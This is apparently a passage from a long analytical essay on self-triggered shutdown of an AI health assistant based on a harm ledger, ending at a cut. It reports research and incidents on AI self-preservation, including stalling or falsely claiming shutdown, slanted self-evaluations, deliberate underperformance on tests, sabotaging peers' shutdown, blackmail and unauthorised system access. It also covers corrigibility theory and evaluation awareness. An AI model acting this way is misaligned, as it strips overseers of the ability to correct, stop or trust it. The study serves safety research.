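Requiring proof is the obvious defence against invented harms, but it also excludes real ones. If the assistant accepted only deaths with full medical records, it might block all 17 invented deaths along with 23 of the 45 real ones. Its balance would then be +$190 million. An operator who wanted a low count could adopt the same rule and truthfully say it protects against fraud.

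### A false tip in Philadelphia

AI systems already put false reports into other people's records, sometimes without anyone intending it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders on July 18, 2026. The model falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

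Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. The evidence had been in police records since July, but nobody counted it as a harm until someone went looking.

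The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A ledger with categories copied from those instructions could easily have lacked one for the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is reasonable for a tip that went to spam, but the model did nothing to make it end up there.

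More serious events can also go unrecorded for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. On July 30, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. The July count therefore included at most 75% of the cases. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter picked out, and found nothing else as severe.

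Anthropic published these findings even though they were embarrassing, so there is no sign here of a company hiding harms. But if an operator that is looking for harms can miss a break-in for seven months, one that would prefer not to know has ample opportunity to overlook them.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Companies that certify their own products have miscounted harms both by gaming tests and by keeping quiet. Carmakers in the United States run most of the official emissions tests on their own cars and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency. In September 2015 the agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. If the worst of them only just passed in the laboratory, the official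 record contained a fortieth of their nitrogen oxide emissions, so b/d was 40.

Volkswagen accepted a statement of facts when it agreed to plead guilty in January 2017. After researchers measured its cars' excess emissions on the road in 2014, employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. Engineers had also made the software better at recognizing emissions tests by using the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car on test rollers. The deception ended after an employee told California regulators about it in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions. The criminal penalty was $2.8 billion.

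The late o3 snapshot resembles those cars in that its conduct depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. Volkswagen's engineers decided to cheat, but training on a ledger score could produce similar behavior without anyone deciding on it, so there would be no employee who knew about it and might tell a regulator.

Boeing's failure was more about what its staff didn't pass on than about false measurements. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), authorises some Boeing employees to check the company's designs on its behalf. The House of Representatives' transportation committee examined this arrangement in its September 2020 report on the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

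Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the FAA. Boeing had a financial reason to treat the software as easy to handle, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the new model. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

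A ledger could go wrong in the same way even if every entry were accurate. If the operator assumed that 3% of wrongly reassured users stay at home, and withheld an internal study that found 9%, the assistant would count 15 deaths instead of 45. The crashes at least forced an investigation, but 45 deaths that look like ordinary illness might never prompt one.

### Taking the reward away from the ledger

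A defender of self-judgment can answer that these faults all come from incentives, which can change. The developer could keep the balance out of training, the operator could stop using it to choose between versions, and someone who earns nothing from the service could set the categories. The o3 result partly supports this reply. The snapshot that broke its promise 87% of the time did so only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so what it had learned about rewards accounted for most of the broken promises.

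But the ledger is the fullest record of the assistant's mistakes, and a developer who can't train on it has to correct those mistakes with poorer information. One compromise is to train on half of the conversations and calculate the balance from the rest. Doubling the deaths counted in the second half gives an estimate of the total, but the typical chance error is about seven deaths, or $67 million, which is more than enough to make a true balance of −$40 million appear positive. The split also fails if the assistant writes its own entries, because a habit of vague recording learned on one half carries over to the other, so the developer would need a different model to keep the records.

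Somebody also has to find out what the ledger is missing. A second, independent count is more useful for this than a random sample of users, since 10,000 users out of a million would include fewer than one of the 45 deaths on average. Suppose hospitals identify 20 deaths that followed the assistant's advice, and 12 of those are in the ledger. The recording rate is then about 60%, so the ledger's 27 deaths imply 45 in all. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a later catch.

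This estimate is too optimistic if hospitals and the assistant tend to notice the same deaths. Hospitals would also need to match patients with their conversations, which would cost money and expose very private information to more people.

Even if all of this worked, those of the 100 services that undercount their harms would still outlast those that count accurately, because under self-triggered withdrawal each service's own balance decides whether it survives. This would happen even with no reward in training and no interference from an operator. The only way to stop it is to let someone else's count decide which services continue, and whoever does that counting will have incentives too.

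## Would a system act on a verdict against itself?

Suppose an honest count puts the health assistant at −$40 million and everyone accepts the figure. Under self-triggered withdrawal, the assistant still has to end its own service. The operator could connect the balance to the off switch with a few lines of ordinary code, so that the assistant would stay on only if it interfered. Alternatively, the operator could give the assistant a shutdown command, which it could avoid by never using it. Researchers have tried both arrangements in simulations. Models often failed to let the shutdown happen, and some falsely reported that they had complied.

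### Handing an agent a decision about itself

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to this situation. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about the agent itself, which the agent can carry out with simulated tools. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report on its own faulty dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its permanent decommissioning. The person then stays silent, so an agent that stalls gets no reminder.

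The benchmark measures *self-preservation*, meaning behaviour that, for whatever reason, prevents, delays or reverses a system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. A language model other than the one being tested rated how far each agent went, and a rule-based check of the tool-call log showed whether the necessary step had happened.

Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all runs, the step the person needed never happened. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the average across models is a poor guide to any one model.

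In 43% of the self-preservation cases, an operator who read only the conversation would have believed that the service was closing. Usually the agent promised to take the step and never did. Less often, it claimed to have taken the step when it hadn't.

Some of the resistance may be better behaviour than the score suggests. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61% of its runs, but it seldom hid anything or interfered with a shutdown. In 43% of its cases, it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though they grant that deferring can be reasonable. The off-switch game implies that deferring is often the best choice, provided the system pauses while it waits.

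Gemini 3.1 Pro's similar score is more worrying. It blocked the shutdown or other change in nearly nine in ten of its cases, acted covertly in 55%, and intervened directly against it in 46%.

### Reporting a fault and judging oneself

Long before any shutdown, an assistant that keeps its own ledger has to make two of the benchmark's nine kinds of decision: whether to report its own faults, and how to judge or give advice about itself. Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power (69% of runs). They resisted second most often when they had to report their own faults, and accepting shutdown ranked near the middle. The ranking is rough, because two of the nine kinds had only two scenarios each, but it suggests that the assistant could be more likely to fail to record a death than to fail to switch itself off, in which case the shutdown trigger would never go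 off.

When agents had to evaluate themselves or recommend whether they should be kept, 65% of the self-preservation cases were covert. An agent could submit a slanted recommendation through the tool call the operator expected, so checks of the tool log flagged only about a quarter of these cases. Similarly, an operator who only checked that the assistant filed its ledger every month would not see whether the entries were slanted.

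In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) let agents write the analysis that decides whether they stay in service, to look for *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what people intended. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the set-up. For one model and prompt, removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated scheming. In another comparison, also with one model and prompt, telling the agent that the user would later read its spreadsheet raised scheming by up to 25 percentage points, whereas an auditor would hope for a decrease.

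### How much the system stands to lose

In 12 of the SURVAIVAL scenarios, Zhang and colleagues changed one condition at a time. Initially, every condition pushed the agent towards self-preservation. For example, it faced permanent deletion, nobody would review its actions, and the work would probably fail without it.

| Change to the scenario | Runs in which self-preservation blocked the needed step |
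|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The agent faces restriction, and keeps its data | 12% |
| Someone or something else can cover the work | about 16% |
| The step happens unless the agent blocks it | about 16% |
| A better successor is ready | about 19% (no clear effect) |
| A regulator or outside reviewer gets the full log | about 20% (no clear effect) |

The off-switch calculations favoured a pause over permanent shutdown because a pause keeps the chance to correct a mistake. Milder triggers also have a practical advantage, because systems are more likely to comply with them. Replacing deletion with restriction halved the blocked steps, though the effect varied by model. It cut Claude Haiku 5.5's blocked steps by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to any of the changes.

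The row about the default compares a step that ordinary code carries out with one that the assistant has to command. When the step was already scheduled, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often (35% of runs, up from 30%), mostly by objecting openly, but fewer of them prevented the step. When the step was left to them, they tended to agree to it, put it off and return to other work.

All 12 scenarios follow the same storyline, though, and a real operator would presumably push back at some point. The percentages are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how many real systems would refuse.

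### Survival or unfinished work?

Debate over the earlier experiments has largely been about why models resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. With no instruction about complying, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown 79 times out of 100. When the prompt explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it prevented it 7 times out of 100, according to Chin (2026) in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*.

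In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda offered a mundane explanation for the shutdown resistance in Palisade's test. Shutdown would prevent the model from finishing its task, and the prompt didn't make clear which took priority. When they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, they found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. Once the prompt said that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

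That remedy did not work for every model. Palisade repeated the tests in October 2025 with a stronger instruction that put shutdown above everything else, and Chin reports that Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. But the two sides are closer than this suggests, since Palisade's own paper is titled *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026).

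SURVAIVAL suggests that unfinished work partly explains why agents try to preserve themselves. In the self-preservation cases, agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. When something else could cover the work, cases citing the task roughly halved and the others did not change.

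A system's stated reasons can mislead. gpt-oss-120b's private reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation runs, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact are better evidence of why a system acts. In one pair, agents deliberately answered a knowledge test wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. In another, a coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of runs normally, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, although telling the person about the notes would have been enough to protect them.

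The clinic's notes are probably the more relevant case for the health assistant. The assistant's work is never finished, because there is always another user with chest pain, and shutting it down would leave some of those people worse off. A model could keep the service running out of what looks like concern for patients, but 45 people a year would still die on its advice, just as they would if it were protecting itself.

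### Votes for one's own removal

Models can also be too willing to be removed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a simulated fishery. They write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and a law that passes takes effect automatically. Some laws permanently remove a member. In the harshest version, the lake can't feed all five.

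Rehm froze one moment of the game and had eight models vote, many times over, on a single law that removes one named agent. Only the surrounding conditions and a short note in the prompt changed. These were the votes when the lake was at its worst and the law named the voter:

| Note in the prompt | Votes for one's own removal |
|---|---|
| Agents have a duty to the community | 91% |
| No note | 34% |
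| Agents should act in their own interest | 2.5% |

The agents' votes depended partly on whether their removal would help. Without a note, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when supplies were tight and 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. The note about duty changed almost nothing when fish were plentiful and removing someone would have saved nobody. The choice of note still had a much larger effect than the state of the lake, changing the acceptance rate by nearly 90 percentage points compared with 30.

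In a second experiment, Rehm varied when the removal would happen, using a law from one of the games. The law removes an agent once a certain condition holds. If the condition already held, the preview shown to voters named the agent to be removed, and the law won 8.3% of the votes. If the condition lay in a later round, the preview named nobody, and the same law won 54.7%. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so voters had not simply missed it. Showing them the full program lowered approval of both versions but did not close the gap.

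A self-shutdown rule is a deferred removal of this kind. When the health assistant enters service, its ledger is empty and the rule poses no particular threat. A model that endorses the rule at that point tells its operator little about what it would do once the balance turns negative. In the live games, Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

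The analogy is imperfect because Rehm's agents only voted on whether to adopt a law and never had to carry one out. Their votes show what they would agree to, but not whether they would act on it. Newer, stronger models are also now available, and they may be steadier.

### One sentence in either direction

Suppose two copies of the health assistant each have a ledger that shows a negative balance. The one in Leeds does more harm than good. The one in York saves more people than it harms, but a competitor has filled its ledger with invented deaths. If both respond to wording as Rehm's voters did, each will shut down about 91% of the time when its instructions mention a duty to the public, and York will usually lose a good service. When the instructions mention looking after its own interests, each will stay on about 97.5% of the time, and the Leeds assistant will usually go on causing deaths.

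The exact rates are borrowed from a fishing game and shouldn't be taken literally, but the change in wording shifts both assistants' rates in the same direction. A system that nearly always complies adds no more to the ledger's verdict than a line of code would, and one that nearly always refuses can veto correct verdicts. A capable model would be worth involving if it shut down in Leeds and questioned the ledger in York, and changing the wording doesn't help it tell the two cases apart.

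The wording also comes from people with interests of their own. An operator that wanted to keep the assistant running could write "many people depend on you" into its instructions. The statement is true, and an honest operator might write it too. Someone who wanted the assistant shut down could tell it the opposite, much as a stranger persuaded Perez's agent to shut down by using the owner's name.

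A defender of self-shutdown could propose that the operator settle on one wording, test it and let nobody change it. That would help, and clear priorities reduced resistance in Palisade's tests. But the conditions that mattered in SURVAIVAL differed from model to model, so wording that produces steady behaviour in one version might not do so in its replacement.

### Asking another model to do it

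If the assistant can't reliably switch itself off, a second model could do it, just as a different company's model could judge the ledger. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models will shut down other agents. According to Rehm's summary, models sabotaged an operator's shutdown of another agent even though they had nothing to lose by allowing it. SURVAIVAL found similar results for closely connected systems. When the task was to shut down a related agent, such as another instance of the same model, 70% of the self-preservation cases involved direct intervention, compared with 19% across all kinds of decision.

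Rehm's voters protected each other much less. Approval of removing a peer fell by only 10 percentage points with a note that the removed agent would not survive. It fell by 28 points with a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, and the law on the ballot met none of those conditions. Potter's agents had also demanded due process before a peer's shutdown.

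This is mildly encouraging for an operator, who can't do much about a model's general reluctance but can supply documents, evidence and a warning. Nobody has shown that doing so would remove the resistance. Until someone does, it is doubtful that a second model can guarantee that the first one stops, particularly if the two are copies.

### When the model suspects a test

All of this evidence comes from invented situations, and models often notice. In SURVAIVAL, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B privately reasoned that they were probably in a test in 95% and 98% of runs, respectively. They still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48%. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%, so suspicion of being tested probably does not explain most of the resistance.

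The low scores are harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 4%, may accept shutdown, or it may recognise that it is being tested. Zhang and colleagues had saved reasoning from only three models, and Gemini 4 Argon was not one of them. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that they cite, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it described the situation as real and 6.5% of the time when it called the situation a test.

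More recent models may be even more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task saying it was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, which had nothing to do with shutdown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices got better or worse.

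OpenAI researchers compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling models "this is a test" made no significant difference. Stating a purpose for the test changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes moving them in opposite directions. A model might refuse to shut down in a test because it thinks it is being tested on whether it abandons patients, and then comply with a real order. So nobody can simply adjust SURVAIVAL's 26.4% up or down to get a figure for real services.

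Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out how it interprets a situation, but this method may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

Another approach is to take real conversations and see how a new model would continue them, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This works for things that happen every day. But a service is decommissioned at most once, so the health assistant's operator would have no real conversations about decommissioning to start from.

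The operator would have to test this with drills. If the assistant shut down correctly in all of 100 drills, the operator could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 3%, but only if the assistant treated a real decommissioning like a drill. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that violates this assumption. It argues against its own shutdown only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review its answers. Ten standard methods for drawing out hidden behaviour could not distinguish it from a harmless model.

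A little extra training on examples of the behaviour, with most of the model's parameters frozen, did distinguish the models, because the one that already had the behaviour learned it faster. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. To use it, an operator would also need to know which behaviour to look for and have access to train the model. A hospital renting the assistant from another company may not have that access.

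## Can a rule of self-shutdown be made safe?

Suppose the drills go well, and the health assistant keeps an accurate ledger and reliably ends its own service when the balance falls below zero. It might still shut itself down in a harmful way, and the people who use it might suffer from losing it.

### The shutdown problem

AI safety researchers mostly want a system to leave its off switch alone. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what goals would make a capable system do that. The system should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and any systems it builds should obey the button too. It should have no incentive to press the button, get others to press it, or stop them from pressing it. Otherwise, it should do its job. Thornley (2024) likewise writes in *The shutdown problem* that the system should neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the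 button.

These two demands are hard to meet together. Suppose a system scores 100 for doing its job if it stays on, and some other score for shutting down if the operator presses the button, which happens with probability 0.2. The system could reassure the operator, lowering the probability to 0.1, or provoke the operator, raising it to 0.3, but the effort of doing either would cut its job score to 95. Reassuring the operator raises the system's expected score if shutdown scores less than 55, and provoking the operator raises it if shutdown scores more than 135. Between those values, the system has no incentive to manipulate. If manipulation lowers the job score by only 1 point instead of 5, this safe range shrinks to between 91 and 107. A system that can manipulate people easily must therefore be almost exactly indifferent to shutdown.

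Soares and colleagues examined a correction that keeps a system indifferent to shutdown by crediting it, when it is shut down, with the value it could have expected from continuing to run. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so simply watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the system can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. It then continues only after heads, so continuing is worth 10, and shutdown earns the same credit. The system therefore arranges to be shut down after every disappointing result and has reason to take wild gambles beforehand. To an outside observer, it would look like a system that conscientiously keeps its ledger, because it shuts down whenever things go badly.

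Thornley proves that the difficulty is more general. Under some mild-looking conditions, a system that prefers outcomes in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. ("Prefers" describes how the system chooses and implies nothing about feelings.) A system with no preference would avoid the problem, but useful systems will usually have one. Suppose a system finds between zero and five facts, in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run.

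Another theorem is that the more patient a system is, meaning the more it will give up now for a later gain, the more it will give up now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. Thornley is exploring systems that don't rank some pairs of outcomes, which is different from ranking them equal.

### What a ledger rule breaks

A ledger rule is designed to make the assistant cause its own shutdown, so it breaks the ban on causing shutdown. It can also break the ban on preventing shutdown. If the designer makes the rule a goal, so that the assistant prefers to run when its balance is positive and to be off when it is negative, Thornley's result applies in both directions. With a balance of +$160 million, the assistant has a reason to resist an operator who wants to replace it with the nurses' phone line, even though the phone line would do more good. With a balance of −$40 million,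 it has a reason to get around an operator who wants to keep it on while engineers repair a fault.

The ledger also gives the assistant a second way to cause its own shutdown. An assistant that preferred to be off could record invented deaths until the total triggered shutdown. An accurate ledger rules that out, but the assistant could still trigger shutdown by giving worse advice and causing real deaths.

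The danger is what a system might do to get someone to press its shutdown button, which Soares and colleagues worry could include deliberate harm. A self-shutdown rule is therefore easier to defend if the system gains nothing from meeting the trigger and a mistaken shutdown does little damage. Putting the threshold in ordinary code outside the model helps with the first condition, because nobody then has to reward the model for shutting down. A rule that ends only a single faulty copy meets the second.

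### Systems that seek their own shutdown

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles between such a system and its off switch, and remove them once it had done useful work. If the system became strong enough to get past the obstacles itself, it would switch itself off instead of using its new abilities on the world.

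Conitzer's safety valve is similar, but it also gives the system an ordinary job as a second goal in case it fails at the first. A deliberately weak barrier separates the system from its switch, and a much stronger one separates it from the outside world. A system with any ability that would alarm its designers should be able to get past the weak barrier.

The trigger in both designs is dangerous capability, not net harm. An assistant that gives bad advice because it is poor at medicine would never set it off, however many people died, but a highly capable and harmless one might. The advantage is that the valve doesn't require a count of deaths and can act before anyone has died, whereas a ledger is little use against a catastrophe that happens before any harm has been recorded.

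Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing use below some level, and developers can reward it in training. Second, the goal of shutting down has a natural end. A system told to make a thousand paperclips could be 99.999% sure that it had succeeded and still have a reason to make more, whereas a system that has shut down can do nothing further. Third, people learn from the shutdown that the system has acquired a dangerous ability, even if nobody was watching for it. Conitzer adds that designers can use the valve on top of other safety methods.

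A ledger rule gets little of the first benefit, because "more harm than good" is about as hard to define as human flourishing.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that the valve would work under four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level must be enough to reach the switch. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That system must switch itself off at once. People must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and the last depends on people, whom the design doesn't control.

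### Harmful routes to the off switch

If people control the off switch, a system that aims to be shut down may achieve this fastest by upsetting them. Goldstein and Robinson imagine a system that should draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that someone will turn it off. They argue that this is a safe way to fail, since the designers can adjust the system and try again. They also suggest a *slow shutdown*, which cuts the system's computing power until it is nearly off and can no longer scheme. Misbehaving would then be a worse way for the system to reach its goal than doing its task.

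The reply is convincing for pictures, because people notice them at once and nobody dies. The health assistant's equivalent is dangerous advice, which could kill people for months before anyone reacted.

A system might also take drastic steps to make sure it is shut down. In Conitzer's extreme case, it blows up the world. More realistically, a system that aims to stay off permanently has a reason to disable anyone who could restart it, and Goldstein and Robinson note that one that seeks a temporary shutdown might set up defences against being deleted while it is off. A system that counted every copy as itself might try to destroy them all. Goldstein and Robinson answer that simply trying to use the switch is more reliable than fighting humanity, because people would try to block the fight. That is plausible when the switch is within reach, but these designs keep it out of reach for most of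 the system's working life.

Delay is a more ordinary problem. A system might postpone its shutdown to prepare for it, or because earlier training taught it to complete every task. Agents in the shutdown experiments have already postponed shutdown to finish their work.

Shutting down an AI system may not stop other systems it has started. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Under their indifference scheme, it would have no incentive to make the machines respond to the off button if doing so were even slightly inconvenient. Even machines that did respond could hurt someone by stopping at once, and part of the system might have to run for days to take down a half-finished structure. The health assistant might have passed patients to other agents that keep sending them advice after it shuts down.

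Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking system to build helpers that also seek shutdown, because an unreliable helper would endanger its plans just as an unreliable AI endangers ours. But a system that will soon be off has little to lose from what its helpers do afterwards.

Conitzer admits that some of these scenarios may seem fanciful for today's AI. Most of them are less of a concern if ordinary code switches the model off and nothing rewards the model for shutting down. The leftover helpers and the operator remain problems.

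### Restarting with a weaker rule

An operator whose assistant shut itself down at a balance of −$40 million could lower the threshold to −$50 million and restart it. If the next year's balance were −$60 million, the operator could lower the threshold again, to −$75 million. After a few such changes, each of which looks small, the rule would no longer shut the assistant down.

Conitzer raises the same problem for the safety valve. If the operator immediately turns the system back on and merely makes the switch harder to reach, the original safeguard was pointless. Competition makes this worse because it favors whoever will accept the most risk. Some companies might leave the valve out so that the system wastes no time trying to shut itself down.

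Restarting a system is sometimes acceptable. A simple test is whether the operator has changed the system or only the rule. Anthropic, for example, added a new filter to Fable 5 before bringing it back.

### When people have come to depend on it

Conitzer describes a system that works so well behind its barrier that people come to depend on it, perhaps for survival, until one day it finds its way to the switch. To avoid this, the route to the switch should be one that a system finds either immediately or never. A ledger trigger can instead fire after years of use, because harm can build up for that long before the balance turns negative. By then, doctors may have lost some of their skills and the phone line may have closed.

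*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a German assessment catalogue, tells developers to identify situations in which the system would have to stop, document how stopping would affect people, work processes and the organisation, and compare those effects with the damage from not stopping. Their plans should cover short-term, mid-term and permanent shutdown, as well as shutting down single functions. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) adds the question of what people will do instead of using the system. Judges who lose a discriminatory sentencing tool can work as they did before they had it, but patients can't go back to a phone line that has closed.

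Using invented figures for the disruption, stopping the health assistant overnight leaves people without advice and causes ten deaths, or $100 million of harm. With three months' notice, people find other help and only two die, but the assistant goes on doing harm during those months.

| Deaths the assistant causes in a year | Yearly balance | Harm from stopping overnight | Harm from stopping with three months' notice |
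|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −$40 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| 200 | −$1,590 million | $100 million | about $418 million |

Giving notice before shutting down is better than stopping at once unless the assistant causes more than 73 deaths a year, so a rule that always requires the same response will be wrong in some cases.

### GPT-4o and the companion apps

People have already lost AI systems they relied on, both suddenly and with warning. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its chat service, but it brought GPT-4o back within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. It retired GPT-4o from the service on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised chatbots until April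 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user wished for a chance to say goodbye. Having no choice seems to have angered people separately from losing the model. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. But 31 posts is a small group, and the whole set came from only 381 accounts.

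Announcing a model's retirement in advance did not prevent a second protest. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the announced retirement rather than the earlier, sudden one. This doesn't show that notice made the protest worse, because the second removal was final and the movement already existed. Among posts that contained a demand, 46% were demands for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model, and about 1% for compensation or other redress. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its work.

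The companion apps are a closer parallel to a ledger, because harm was the reason for withdrawal. On July 15, 2026, Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect, and two large chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, ended their personalised characters that day, as both had announced beforehand. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao also let users view and export their conversations until October 15. Qwen offered no such period.

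Doubao's users grieved anyway. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a student who had talked to one character for more than five hours a day and afterwards looked for it in every new chatbot she tried. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days. Similar reactions occur outside China. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that active users of the American companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology.

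*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. If the ledger counted users' grief over losing a system as a reason to keep it, a harmful system could stay in service longer by making people more dependent on it.

Grief over losing a service is a reason to end it carefully, but it generally doesn't justify keeping a harmful service running unless the yearly loss is tiny. Suppose ending the service would cause $100 million of distress whenever it happened, and its net impact is −$40 million a year. Waiting a year would add $40 million of harm without avoiding the distress, and more people would become attached in the meantime.

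### Worse systems may take its place

Retirement helps only if users end up no worse off. Assume a million people use the health assistant in a year when its balance is −$40 million. A careless rival has no ledger and causes 90 deaths per million users, with all other effects the same, so its balance would be −$490 million per million users. If half of the assistant's users move to the rival and the rest use nothing, total harm rises from $40 million to $245 million. Retirement does more harm than good if more than about 8% of users move to the rival.

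The result reverses if enough of them use the nurses' phone line. If 10% go to the rival and 20% to the phone line, the total is about +$4 million.

There is little evidence on where people go. Some users in Sixth Tone's report rebuilt their characters on other platforms, one of them for a fee, and found the copies disappointing. Wu found that only 2.3% of the interpretable posts about GPT-4o were mainly about alternatives, though people who had already switched had less reason to post.

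*Shutdown-Seeking AI* describes a related problem as a "safety tax". The more a safety measure reduces a system's usefulness, the more some firms will want to skip it, and a few firms could be enough to create serious risks. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development and giving the released products other goals, which would leave those products without the tripwire. A ledger can't avoid the tax this way, because it has almost nothing to record until the public uses the system.

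An operator could use the replacement argument as a general excuse, since the worse the rivals are, the longer a harmful service may keep running. The argument is sound only if somebody has checked where users would go, and the assistant can't see its rivals' ledgers. A rule that bound every competing service would remove most of the problem.

### Slow, announced and reversible

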